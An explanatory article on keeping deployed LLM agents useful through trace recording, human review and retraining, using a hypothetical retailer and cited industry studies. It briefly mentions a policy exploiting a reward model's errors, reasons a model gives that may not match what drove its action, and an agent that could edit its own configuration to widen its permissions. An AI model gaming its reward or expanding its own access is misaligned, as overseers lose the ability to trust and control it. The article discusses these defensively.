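# Improving deployed LLM agents with human feedback, human review and retraining

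## What a deployed agent is and why it has to keep learning

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out tasks over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents and write software. The model normally stays as its developers left it, while the company's products, rules and customers change. To keep the agent useful, the company records the agent's failures, has people check its work, turns their judgements into training data, retrains the model and tests the new version before release. But the most useful records for training are ordinary business records, which may contain personal data, passwords and trade secrets. A model trained on these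 records can later reveal that information.

### Inside the agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's basic mechanism as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Software called the harness runs this loop. It turns the model's text into real actions, feeds the results back as text, and can stop for a person's approval before a risky step. Other software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and memory. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on agents in engineering firms, defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

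A hypothetical retailer has a support agent that handles 10,000 cases a week. In one case, a customer writes that a kettle bought 20 days ago is the wrong colour and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, opens the returns policy, finds that it allows returns within 30 days, issues a return label and writes a reply. The retailer keeps a full record of each case, called a trace, which includes the messages, tool calls, results and outcome.

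An agent's underlying model consists of numbers called weights, usually billions of them, which determine how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Only training changes the weights. An agent that handles 10,000 cases in a week therefore handles the last with the same weights as the first, and the model has learned nothing from the cases in between.

Anything else the model needs must reach it as text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time. This includes the company's instructions, the returns policy, the order record and the conversation so far. A model bought from an outside developer has no built-in knowledge of a firm's internal tools and processes, as *DUCTILE* points out, so it depends on the window for that knowledge. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system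 as a pair, (π_θ, π_S), where π_θ stands for the weights and π_S for the lasting but editable material around them, such as tools, memories and documents. An employee can edit a document in minutes and see exactly what changed, whereas changing the weights takes a training run that can affect any part of the model's behaviour.

Now the retailer cuts the return period from 30 days to 14. Suppose 300 of the week's cases are returns between day 15 and day 30. Every approval among them would have been correct last week but is now a mistake. Editing the policy document may be enough to fix this. But if the retailer had earlier fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of data) on old tickets, its weights now make it more likely to approve a return on day 20, and the new text in the context window has to overcome that.

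How much a company can improve an agent by editing text alone is an open question. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating the same model, some by rewriting its instructions and others by changing its weights. The methods that rewrote instructions learned each new task quickly but then lost some of what they had gained. One of them raised accuracy on finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. The paper concludes that instructions alone are not enough in most of the settings it tested. However, the model had only 8 billion weights, and a larger one may make better use of written instructions, especially for a single clear rule like the retailer's.

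### Drift

Drift is a growing mismatch between what an agent learned and the situation it now works in. It can be slow or sudden, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* shows that a model should respond differently to each. When a trend moves slowly, as company accounts do from year to year, the model should keep the structure that persists and ignore the noise of any one year. When a single fact changes, it should replace that fact and leave the rest of its knowledge alone. The retailer faces slow drift as its product range shifts, and sudden drift on the day the new return period takes effect.

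Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, trace such changes to four causes. The agent's surroundings may change for reasons unrelated to it, as with seasons and markets. The goals may change, as they did when the retailer's management redefined a correct answer. The agent's own actions may also change its surroundings, since more customers will ask for refunds if it grants them easily. And some situations never came up in training. Behdin and colleagues conclude that a system should keep learning for as long as it receives a usable measure of its success. They exempt tasks that don't change and are small enough to solve completely, such as checkers, for which a perfect program exists. Customer support is unlikely to fit that exemption.

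Drift can occur even when policy and demand stay the same. Lin and colleagues imagine an agent that computes response times from a company's server logs. A software update renames one field in the logs, and the next day the agent starts to fail. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tests agents on separate streams of tasks in which the subject matter, the sequence of work, or the tools and environment change, and on a stream that combines these changes. For the retailer, they would correspond to a new product line, a new refund procedure and a new order system, each of which needs a different repair.

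*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) is the best-known measurement of how language models age. Its benchmark, Daily Oracle, automatically turns each day's news into questions about what will happen, such as the starting price of a new phone. A range of models answered 31,510 questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. When the models had no access to articles, their average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.68% to 50.74%, about what random guessing would achieve, and on multiple-choice questions from 58.30% to 51.69%.

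Those are losses of about 14 and 7 percentage points. The benchmark is sometimes cited for a larger loss. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, write that models lost more than 20 percentage points within a few years. That claim is based on a 21.55% fall in true/false accuracy, which is measured relative to the starting accuracy rather than in percentage points. On yearly averages, only one model, Mixtral-8x7B, lost more than 20 points, partly because it often refused to make a prediction and Dai and colleagues counted refusals as errors.

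Even the smaller losses partly reflect the difference between remembering events and forecasting them. Models could answer a question about 2020 from events in their training data, while a question about late 2024 mostly required a forecast. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% a year on questions about events before its training data ended, and by about 19% a year on later ones. The results also cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

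The tests in which the models had documents to read are more informative for a company. When Dai and colleagues let a search system supply recent articles, accuracy improved but still declined over time. Outdated articles sometimes made one model, Llama-3-8B, do worse than no articles at all, and a retailer whose old help page still promises 30 days runs a similar risk. When the models received the article that contained the answer, accuracy came close to 90%, though most still did somewhat worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues attribute this remaining decline to outdated representations inside the models. The questions may also have contributed, since different models wrote them after September 2024. These results suggest that putting a current document in the context window recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the case for retraining depends on how much of the remaining loss it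 can recover.

### How human judgements change the weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on people's opinions of its work. After its first training on web text, a model only continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model that received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. RLHF and related training turn such a model into one that answers the question and stops. The classic procedure has three steps.

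It begins with supervised examples. People write good answers to a range of requests, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more probable. The retailer could use its best employees' replies.

Next comes the reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would score an output. People find it hard to give an answer 6.5 out of 10 consistently, and much easier to say which of two answers is better. So they compare pairs, and the reward model learns to assign scores that fit their choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) credits to Bradley and Terry (1952):

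P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here A and B are two answers to the same request, r_A and r_B are their scores, and P is the probability that a person prefers A. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. P is 50% when the scores are equal, and about 73%, 88% and 95% when A scores 1, 2 and 3 higher than B. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change P, because P depends only on the gap between scores. For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). This penalty is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

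In the last step, optimisation, the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model under training is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a request, y is the policy's answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and E denotes the average over many requests and answers. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it stood after training on the supervised examples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference, then average over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the two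 policies are identical. The developers choose β, which sets how strongly the new policy is penalized for moving away from the reference.

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. For example, suppose the reference model approves a return on day 20 half the time and refuses it half the time, and the reward model now scores a refusal 1 point above an approval. A policy that refuses 90% of the time gains 0.4 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.37. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.037, so the change is worth making. With β = 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, and the best policy refuses only about 62% of the time.

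The penalty exists because reward models are reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the policy was exploiting the training reward model's errors.

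Some later methods train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks where a program can check the answer. The retailer can use both kinds of signal, since a program can check whether an order is less than 14 days old, but people have to judge whether a refusal was courteous.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes classic RLHF as a single-step problem, in which a model receives one request, gives one answer and gets one score. An agent, by contrast, takes many steps, sees only part of its situation, and may learn only at the end whether it succeeded. If it approves the wrong refund at the third step and then writes a well-written reply, a score based only on the reply won't reflect the mistake.

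### From a single training run to a loop

Learning from human comparisons predates chatbots, and an influential 2017 experiment applied it to Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the three steps at OpenAI to improve GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked outputs, four to nine at a time. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the comparison and optimisation steps could be repeated indefinitely, with people judging each new model's output, although most of their own comparisons were of outputs from the earlier, supervised models.

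For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave paid crowdworkers new models roughly once a week, added the fresh comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy each time. To test whether the fresh data mattered, they trained two models on the same number of comparisons, one using only early data and the other using a mixture that included the newer rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture. Their task stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from better examples of good answers. This supports regular retraining, but it is not evidence about drift.

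A company with a deployed agent can get such judgements from its daily work. In human-in-the-loop review, people check, approve or correct the agent's work while it is in use. In periodic retraining, the company gathers these judgements for weeks or months, trains a new version on them and deploys it after testing. Continuous updating trains the agent on live traffic, which shortens the interval between versions to a couple of hours in some products.

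The retailer's agent approves a return on day 20, and a reviewer blocks the approval and writes the correct refusal. The refusal can serve as a supervised example. Paired with the agent's original reply, it also gives a comparison that a reward model can learn from. Training on many such corrections produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, which the retailer tests and deploys. The new version also makes mistakes, and reviewers' corrections of them become training data for the next round.

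Zhao and colleagues report that Airbnb has run a loop of this kind in customer support, where the system suggests replies to a human employee (the "agent" in the paper's title). In more than 5,000 cases, forty employees chose between pairs of suggestions, recorded whether they had used one, and flagged missing information. Airbnb filtered these judgements, retrained its models, evaluated them and redeployed them. The new process cut the time an update took from three months to weeks. In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the old system's 33%. This was a pilot at one company, in a channel where customers could wait hours for an answer, and the model's replies reached customers only through an employee.

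Retraining after every session costs too much, according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, and training on a handful of recent cases erodes a model's general abilities. But if the retailer retrains only every few weeks, it won't have a retrained model on the day its return period drops to 14 days. Until it has one, only the edited policy document and the reviewers can prevent some 300 wrong refunds a week.

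## Recording failures and deciding what to change

An agent's mistake often produces no error message. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues) describes a customer who asked a retail support agent to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier. The agent promised a full refund, but its instructions set a $5 fee for cancellations after two hours, so the right amount was $28. The software logged no error, and the response time was normal. The mistake was recorded only in the trace, and other traces from the same week contained the same mistake.

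A company needs traces detailed enough to show where a case went wrong. It also needs a way to choose a fix, because retraining is only one of several options and usually the slowest.

### What a trace must contain

Ordinary logs hold prompts, replies, tool calls, delays and errors. Yan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents*, argue that such logs help engineers debug an agent but leave out much of what training needs. They propose a standard record in which each step t of a task has six parts:

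e_t = ⟨o_t, h_t, a_t, y_t, r_t, m_t⟩

The observation o_t is the information the agent had at that step, such as a customer's message or the text of a policy. The internal state h_t is the agent's plan or a summary of its reasoning. The action a_t is what the agent did, such as calling a tool or sending a message, and the outcome y_t is what followed, such as the tool's result or the customer's next move. The reward r_t is a score or a written criticism. The metadata m_t covers everything else that matters later, including the model version, cost and time taken.

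In the retailer's kettle case, now under the 14-day rule, the agent approves a refund it should have refused. At the step where it goes wrong, the observation is the order record and the returns policy. The internal state is a note that the order is 20 days old and within the limit. The action is a call to the tool that issues return labels, and the outcome is a label. The reward is a low score from an employee who later finds the mistake. From the messages alone, an engineer would learn only that the agent wrongly approved the refund. The full record also shows whether the agent read an old 30-day policy, misread the new one, or received a wrong date from the order system.

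Yan and colleagues think a plan or a summary of a model's reasoning is enough for diagnosis, so a trace doesn't have to keep every word. Either one is only a clue, because the reasons a model gives may not be what determined its action.

Teams need to decide before launch whether to record the text of conversations, because they cannot recover text that the system never stored. Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry, find production issues with Insights* notes that software for grading an agent's answers needs the text, but Microsoft advises keeping content recording off in live use unless a team needs it. Yan and colleagues want the software that captures traces to remove sensitive details and check permissions before anything reaches the training store, which a later section covers.

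### Late rewards and replay

Often nobody knows the right reward when the agent acts. A customer may reopen a ticket days later, or the accounts department may reverse a refund at the end of the month. Yan and colleagues therefore propose letting people and programs add rewards to a trace later, without changing the original record of events. This matters to the retailer because customers who receive refunds they aren't owed seldom complain. If it counted every case without a complaint as a success, most of the 300 wrong refunds a week would go into the training data as good examples.

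Engineers also have to attribute a late reward to the right step. A reversed refund counts against the whole case, but the cause may be a single misread date. To find that step, engineers need a record of each tool's version, inputs and result, and of whether anyone later corrected that result.

The most reliable way to find the cause of a failure is replay, which means running a recorded case again with one thing changed, such as an instruction, a document or the model, to see whether the agent succeeds. Everything else must stay the same, so the trace has to identify the versions of the model, instructions, tools and searchable documents. Otherwise, an improvement that seems to come from a new instruction might come from an order system that someone repaired in the meantime.

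Yan and colleagues distinguish between events that software can replay exactly, events it can replay only approximately, and events it can't replay at all. For the retailer, software could exactly replay a lookup in a saved copy of the order records. It could only approximate a customer's reply to a new message, by using a simulated customer. It couldn't replay a payment that has left the bank.

Microsoft (2026) recommends that engineers replay the failed trace against the proposed fix as part of every incident review. However, Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* warns that its test runs call the agent's real tools and can alter connected systems even if nobody adopts the change under test. A retailer that replayed 100 refund cases against its live payment system could pay out 100 refunds, so it should give the replayed agent read-only access or a test copy of the system.

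### Choosing among the remedies

Correcting a document is usually the cheapest and quickest fix, and it is just as quick to undo. The correction affects every case in which the agent opens that document, and no others.

A memory is a short note that software retrieves when a similar case comes up. For example, a note might say that one supplier's kettles arrive in another brand's box. Adding a memory takes almost no effort, and deleting it reverses the change. Yan and colleagues recommend memories for facts the agent repeatedly lacks and for lessons that apply narrowly. A memory helps only if the software retrieves it at the right moment, and it can go out of date as easily as a help page.

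Instructions are in the context window in every case, so an edit also affects cases that were going well. Edits are quick to make and reverse, but the company has to test each new version against past successes as well as past failures. One way to limit an edit's reach is to put the instructions in a skill, a separate file that the agent sees only as a short description until a task requires the rest. Komma and colleagues generated skills from traces and report an average gain of 9.2 points on benchmarks modelled on common business tasks, without changing the weights. Microsoft ran these tests on its own product.

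Repairing a tool takes an engineer hours or days, but it can enforce a rule in code. If the refund tool rejects orders more than 14 days old, the agent can't issue a late refund through it, whatever a customer writes. The same limit applies to everyone else who uses the tool, and the company can restore the old version if the new one causes problems.

Changing the weights costs the most and takes the longest. It requires examples, a training run and, since its effects can spread to any task, a fresh test of everything the agent does. The company can go back to the previous checkpoint, but it can't easily take one bad lesson out of the new weights and keep the rest. In return, training can improve abilities that are hard to put into written rules, and the improvement takes up no room in the context window. (The section on continuous updating covers experiments that compare the two approaches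 directly.)

Yan and colleagues want software to make this choice. Their proposed control plane would watch recent traces and select

u* = arg max J(u | A_t, D_t), over all u in U

Here A_t is the current agent, meaning its weights, instructions, memory, tools and safety rules, and D_t is a window of recent traces. U is the set of possible changes, including going back to an earlier version and doing nothing. J measures how much a change would improve the agent, and u* is the change with the highest J. The software would act on statistics such as how often users correct the agent, whether failures cluster around one tool, and the cost of each successful task. Failures in choosing tools would normally lead to editing the instructions or tool descriptions. Updating the weights would need stronger evidence, namely the same kind of failure across many customers, tasks and tool set-ups.

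Those rules of thumb are sensible, and a company can apply them by hand. The formula is less useful because Yan and colleagues leave J general, and estimating J is the hard part. A team can test an instruction edit on 100 replayed cases in an afternoon, but the main way to find out what a training run would achieve is to do one.

Yan and colleagues have built a prototype, AReaL 2.0, of only the branch of their proposal that updates the model's weights. A company redirects its agent's model calls to AReaL's servers, which answer them, record the interactions and pass the records to a training process that updates the same model. The agent's tools and instructions do not change. They describe connecting an existing agent, Hermes, in this way, but give no figures on whether Hermes improved. They have not built the most original part of their proposal, the automatic choice among remedies.

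### What NVIDIA found when it sorted complaints

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) is a rare account of a company sorting real complaints by cause and then retraining. A data flywheel is a loop in which people's use of a system produces the data that improves it. The system was NVInfo AI, an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions on topics such as policies, benefits and holidays. One model, the router, sends each question to one of seven specialised components. Another step rephrases the question to make searching easier, and the system then retrieves documents and writes an answer.

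More than 30,000 employees had access, but only about 800 used the assistant in a given week, asking around 2,000 questions. Over three months they left 1,224 ratings, 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. At that rate of use, about one question in twenty received a rating.

The team traced 26 of the 495 complaints (5.25%) to the router. In one, an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the router sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. To find rephrasing errors, the team read 250 complaints by hand. They found 10 and estimated about 16 (3.2%) in the full set, although 10 in 250 would suggest about 20. In one, the model expanded "RESS" to Resource Planning instead of Real Estate & Site Services. Shukla and colleagues class the remaining 453 complaints (91.5%) as other errors and suggest that the retrieval, ranking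 and answer-writing stages need work.

Automatic sorting went badly. A language model acting as a judge flagged 140 cases as misrouted, but only 32 of them were (the main count has 26). Shukla and colleagues report that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but by their own counts, 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms.

To retrain the router, the team combined the 32 corrected cases with 729 others and removed duplicates. That left 685 examples, about 411 for training and 274 for testing. The original router, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights, scored 96% and took 0.26 seconds. A version with 8 billion weights took 0.08 seconds, about 70% less. It scored 14% without any adjustment, 86% with prompt-tuning (which changes the prompt but not the weights), and 96% after fine-tuning, the same as the original.

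The larger model's 96% may partly reflect how the team built the data. If the 729 other cases were the 729 thumbs-up ones, labelled with that model's own choices, it would automatically score about 96% (729 out of 761). The ten-point gap between prompt-tuning and fine-tuning is more informative, and is decent evidence that changing a small model's weights helps it do one narrow job.

The team judged only four real rephrasing errors suitable as patterns for artificial examples. It used an even larger model to generate 5,000 such examples and set aside 500 for the final test. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.5%, against 73.8% for the original 70-billion-parameter model, and cut the delay from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds. The gain was fewer than 20 of the 500 test questions, which could be due to chance. The test questions were also artificial, so the score is weak evidence of how the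 model would handle the range of questions that employees really ask.

Both results are test scores, and neither measures whether employees later gave fewer thumbs down. Together, the two changes cut about one second from a response time of about 12 seconds. The best-supported benefit is that smaller, cheaper models could take over two steps without an obvious loss of quality. Retraining addressed fewer than one in ten complaints, and some of those might have been fixed without it, by adding an entry for "RESS" to a glossary that the agent could read.

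### An optimiser that proposes changes

Microsoft now sells parts of this process in Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists the status of each part as of 24 November 2026. Insights, which looks for recurring problems in traces, and the evaluation of multi-turn conversations are generally available. The parts still in preview are the tools for experts to annotate traces, scoring against written rubrics, the new features of Agent Optimizer, and Programmed Training, for which customers write their own training procedure and Microsoft runs the hardware.

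According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), the optimiser uses traces, expert annotations and evaluations to rank possible changes to an agent's instructions, skills and choice of model. In the version Microsoft describes, which starts from Insights, a developer first reviews the problems Insights has found, since each is an AI-generated diagnosis and may be wrong. For the problems the developer selects, the optimiser turns the recorded conversations into scenarios for a simulated user and runs the unchanged agent through them. This helps avoid crediting a change with fixing a failure that might not have recurred anyway.

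The optimiser then drafts new instructions or tool descriptions from some of the conversations, tests them on others, and checks that general quality hasn't dropped. If there are too few conversations to split, it can use the same ones for both drafting and testing, and report this. A good score is then very weak evidence of how the changes will perform on new cases.

Brady stresses that the optimiser never changes a live agent by itself. A developer decides whether to adopt its proposal. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* advises against using the preview for production workloads. Better wording cannot supply missing data or fix a broken tool. Microsoft tells teams to rule out outages, a new mix of customer requests and changes to the grading standard before they start an optimisation run, since a stricter grader lowers scores even when the agent's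 behaviour hasn't changed.

Foundry's optimiser edits text and can switch to a different model, while AReaL 2.0 updates weights. The company's staff still have to decide whether a given failure needs an edit or retraining, because neither system does this.

### Sorting the retailer's failures

Suppose that in the first week of the 14-day rule, the retailer's audits, complaints and reopened tickets reveal 500 failed cases. Staff pick 100 at random and read the traces. They check whether the tools returned correct data and whether the documents were up to date, then replay each case with one correction at a time. If the agent refuses the refund when given the new policy, the old document caused the failure.

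| Cause | Cases | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The returns policy still allowed 30 days | 60 | Correct the document |
| The order tool gave the wrong delivery date | 12 | Repair the tool |
| The agent misjudged whether a customer was describing a fault | 10 | Clearer instructions, then perhaps training |
| The agent lacked a fact about one product | 8 | Add a memory |
| The agent promised a refund before checking the order | 6 | Edit the instructions |
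| The agent was right and the complaint was mistaken | 4 | None |

The 60 policy cases represent about 300 a week, so waiting six weeks for a new model would allow about 1,800 wrong refunds. Retraining first could also make things worse, because the retailer's older traces include many approvals on day 20 that were correct at the time and earned good rewards. A model trained on them would learn the old 30-day rule more firmly. Staff can remove or relabel those cases if each trace identifies the policy version the agent read. Even a model that learned the new limit perfectly would be wrong again the next time management changed it.

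After the correction, staff replay the 60 cases. The agent might now refuse 54 and still approve 6, because earlier fine-tuning on old tickets made it more likely to approve refunds. At that rate, it would approve about 30 wrong refunds a week. A date check in the refund tool would stop them immediately, although the agent may still promise a refund that the tool then blocks. The six cases therefore belong in the next round of training.

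The 10 errors of judgement are harder to fix. The retailer accepts returns of faulty goods after 14 days, so when a customer writes that a kettle "switches off too early", the agent has to decide whether the kettle is faulty or the customer dislikes the design. A rule written for kettles would be little help with other products, such as curtains. Staff should still try better instructions with a few worked examples first, since they can use a replay to check within a day whether these help. If the same error persists across products after several rewrites, it fits the pattern for which Yan and colleagues would change the weights.

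Ten cases in a sample of 100 suggest about 50 a week, though the true number could plausibly be between 25 and 90. At 50 a week, the retailer would have 400 examples in eight weeks, about as many as NVIDIA used to train its router. The retailer may need more, because recognising a fault is probably harder to learn than choosing among seven destinations. A person would also have to decide what the agent should have done in each example.

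## Having people review the agent's work

The retailer's staff can review the agent's work while the agent waits for permission to act, when they take over a case it can't finish, or after a case closes. These kinds of review differ in cost and in what a model can learn from them.

### Approving an action before it takes effect

Before acting, the agent pauses, shows a person the action it proposes, and waits for a yes or no. If each decision took 30 seconds, approving one action in each of the retailer's 10,000 weekly cases would take 83 hours of staff time, and customers would wait longer for answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has a record of reliability.

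*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which an agent runs scientific computing jobs. By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders freely, but it needs confirmation to write anywhere else or to submit a job. Without the limit on writing, it could change its own permissions by editing its configuration file. The retailer could let the agent look up orders without approval but require a person to approve refunds above $100. If 400 cases a week involve such refunds, the approvals would take a little over three hours a week.

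When a reviewer approves or rejects an action, that decision labels the action. A rejection is more useful for training if the reviewer also writes down the correct action. Approvals are less useful than rejections, because a reviewer who approves without reading leaves the same record as one who checks.

### Taking over hard cases

The best evidence on takeovers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment that randomly split 647 customer service workers into two groups. One group supervised an agent that handled standard chats, while the other handled every chat themselves. The table compares the 11,069 chats started by the agent to similar chats handled entirely by people.

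| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Rating (out of 5) | Repeat contact within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed over a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| The worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | No clear change |

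Workers could rescue a chat when the agent had merely reached its limits, though it took longer. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. In those chats they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and made less effort to find information or offer a solution. Wang and colleagues attribute this to late handovers, which left workers little hope of repairing the conversation, and recommend that workers step in earlier.

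That is plausible, but Alibaba did not randomize when workers took over, and customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems to begin with. The pay scheme may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone but were paid only by volume for the agent's chats. However, the same pay scheme applied to the handovers that went well.

A takeover provides a training demonstration that starts where the agent failed. Its value depends on the worker's effort. The retailer should check these demonstrations before using them, because chats like those with Taobao's frustrated customers could teach a model to give up.

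Takeovers also miss any failure that nobody notices. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. The agent hands a case to a person when it has low confidence, lacks data or meets a situation outside its set routines. The retailer's agent, reading an old 30-day policy, would approve a refund on day 20 with full confidence, so it wouldn't hand the case to a person.

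### Judging finished work

Reviewing a case after it closes can't stop a wrong refund. But reviewers don't have a customer waiting, and several people can judge the same case. The company can also pick cases at random to estimate how often the agent is wrong. The reviews can produce scores, written reasons, corrected answers and comparisons between answers.

At Nubank, three analysts labelled each case and explained their decisions, and the majority label became the official one. Gupta and colleagues used between 90 and 888 labelled cases per question to tune a language model that then judged other cases, and they consider a few hundred good labels enough. Some of their tests used fewer cases than that. For one question, on how the agent verified customers' input, they had 90 cases and kept 27 of them (30%) for the final test. The tuned judge got 24 of the 27 right (88.9%), while always giving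 the more common answer would have got 21 right (77.8%).

Reviewers also disagree, and simple percentages hide how much. Suppose two of the retailer's reviewers each pass 90% of cases. Even if they decided at random, they would agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two reviewers agree on 85% of cases, κ is 0.17, but Gupta and colleagues look for values above 0.8. If the retailer's reviewers keep disagreeing about whether "switches off too early" describes a fault, management needs to clarify the rule before anyone trains on their labels.

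### Airbnb's pilot

In Airbnb's pilot, the 40 employees judged more than 5,000 cases, about 11 each per day, alongside their normal duties. They recorded which of two suggested replies was better and by how much, whether they had used a suggestion and why, how relevant the retrieved documents were, and what information was missing.

The median times for these four annotations add up to just under six minutes a case, or about an hour a day. The mean times are higher, adding up to almost 16 minutes a case, or nearly three hours a day, possibly because some employees left the form open while doing other things. Zhao and colleagues report that the employees who annotated were about as productive as those who did no annotation.

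A human expert and a language model then checked each judgement against what the employee had sent to the customer, looking for conflicts such as an employee preferring reply A but using reply B. Airbnb had previously collected labels offline, in spreadsheets and a labelling tool. Agreement was higher in the live process than offline for preferences (83.2% against 63.5%), adoption (77.5% against 72.1%) and especially document relevance (92.3% against 43.6%). An employee who has just used a document to answer a customer is well placed to judge whether it helped.

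Airbnb retrained its models on the new labels. For the model that writes replies, it used a method called ORPO, which a later section explains. It compared the retrained models with the original models and with models trained on the offline labels.

| Measure | Original | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
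| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person would cite | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

The paper's main results are relative gains of 11.7% and 14.8% on the two retrieval measures and 8.4% on helpfulness. Employees also adopted suggestions 4.5% more often. The offline labels had already produced about half of the gain on the first retrieval measure and more than half of the gains on the second and on helpfulness, so the larger benefit may be the cut in update time from three months to weeks.

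The test also favoured the live labels. Airbnb trained on the first 90% of the pilot's annotations and tested on the last 10%, so the training and test data came from the same annotation process. A model trained on the live labels could score better by learning these 40 people's habits, which the models trained on offline labels could not learn.

In a separate test of about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues compared annotation during the conversation with annotation afterwards. Timing mattered only for missing information, where agreement was 76.5% during the conversation and 63.9% afterwards. They therefore recommend flagging missing information at once, if the customer can wait, and leaving other annotations until later. Agreement on preferences was about 67% either way, which is close to the 63.5% for offline labels and casts some doubt on the 83.2% in the main comparison.

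Another test removed the automatic filter, a language model that discarded weak or inconsistent examples. The filter had rejected 14.3% of the examples meant for the search models and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies. Without it, the first two measures in the table were 67.0% and 39.4%, and the overlap in sources was 0.112. These scores equal those for offline labels, so on those measures the live labels were better only after filtering.

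Employees' preferences were an incomplete guide to quality, as a person may like a fluent reply but choose not to send it. When Airbnb trained only on replies that employees had marked as clearly better, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap in sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When it kept only those replies that employees had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the overlap in sources rose to 0.137.

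Adoption also depends on the employee. In another Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that staff used suggested replies 28.7% of the time on average, but some always followed the suggestions and others never did. A company that filters by adoption should check whether a few people supply most of its examples.

Finally, Airbnb found that training on a mixture of old and new annotations, rather than new ones alone, raised the share of relevant documents in the top 8 by 8% on older data and by 4% on recent data. The whole process helped stronger models less. The helpfulness score rose from 0.379 to 0.606 for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for a 70-billion-weight version. The pilot was short and covered only English, and Zhao and colleagues warn that annotators may tire over a longer period.

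### How many cases to review

Suppose the retailer's reviewers read n randomly chosen cases and find errors in a share p of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

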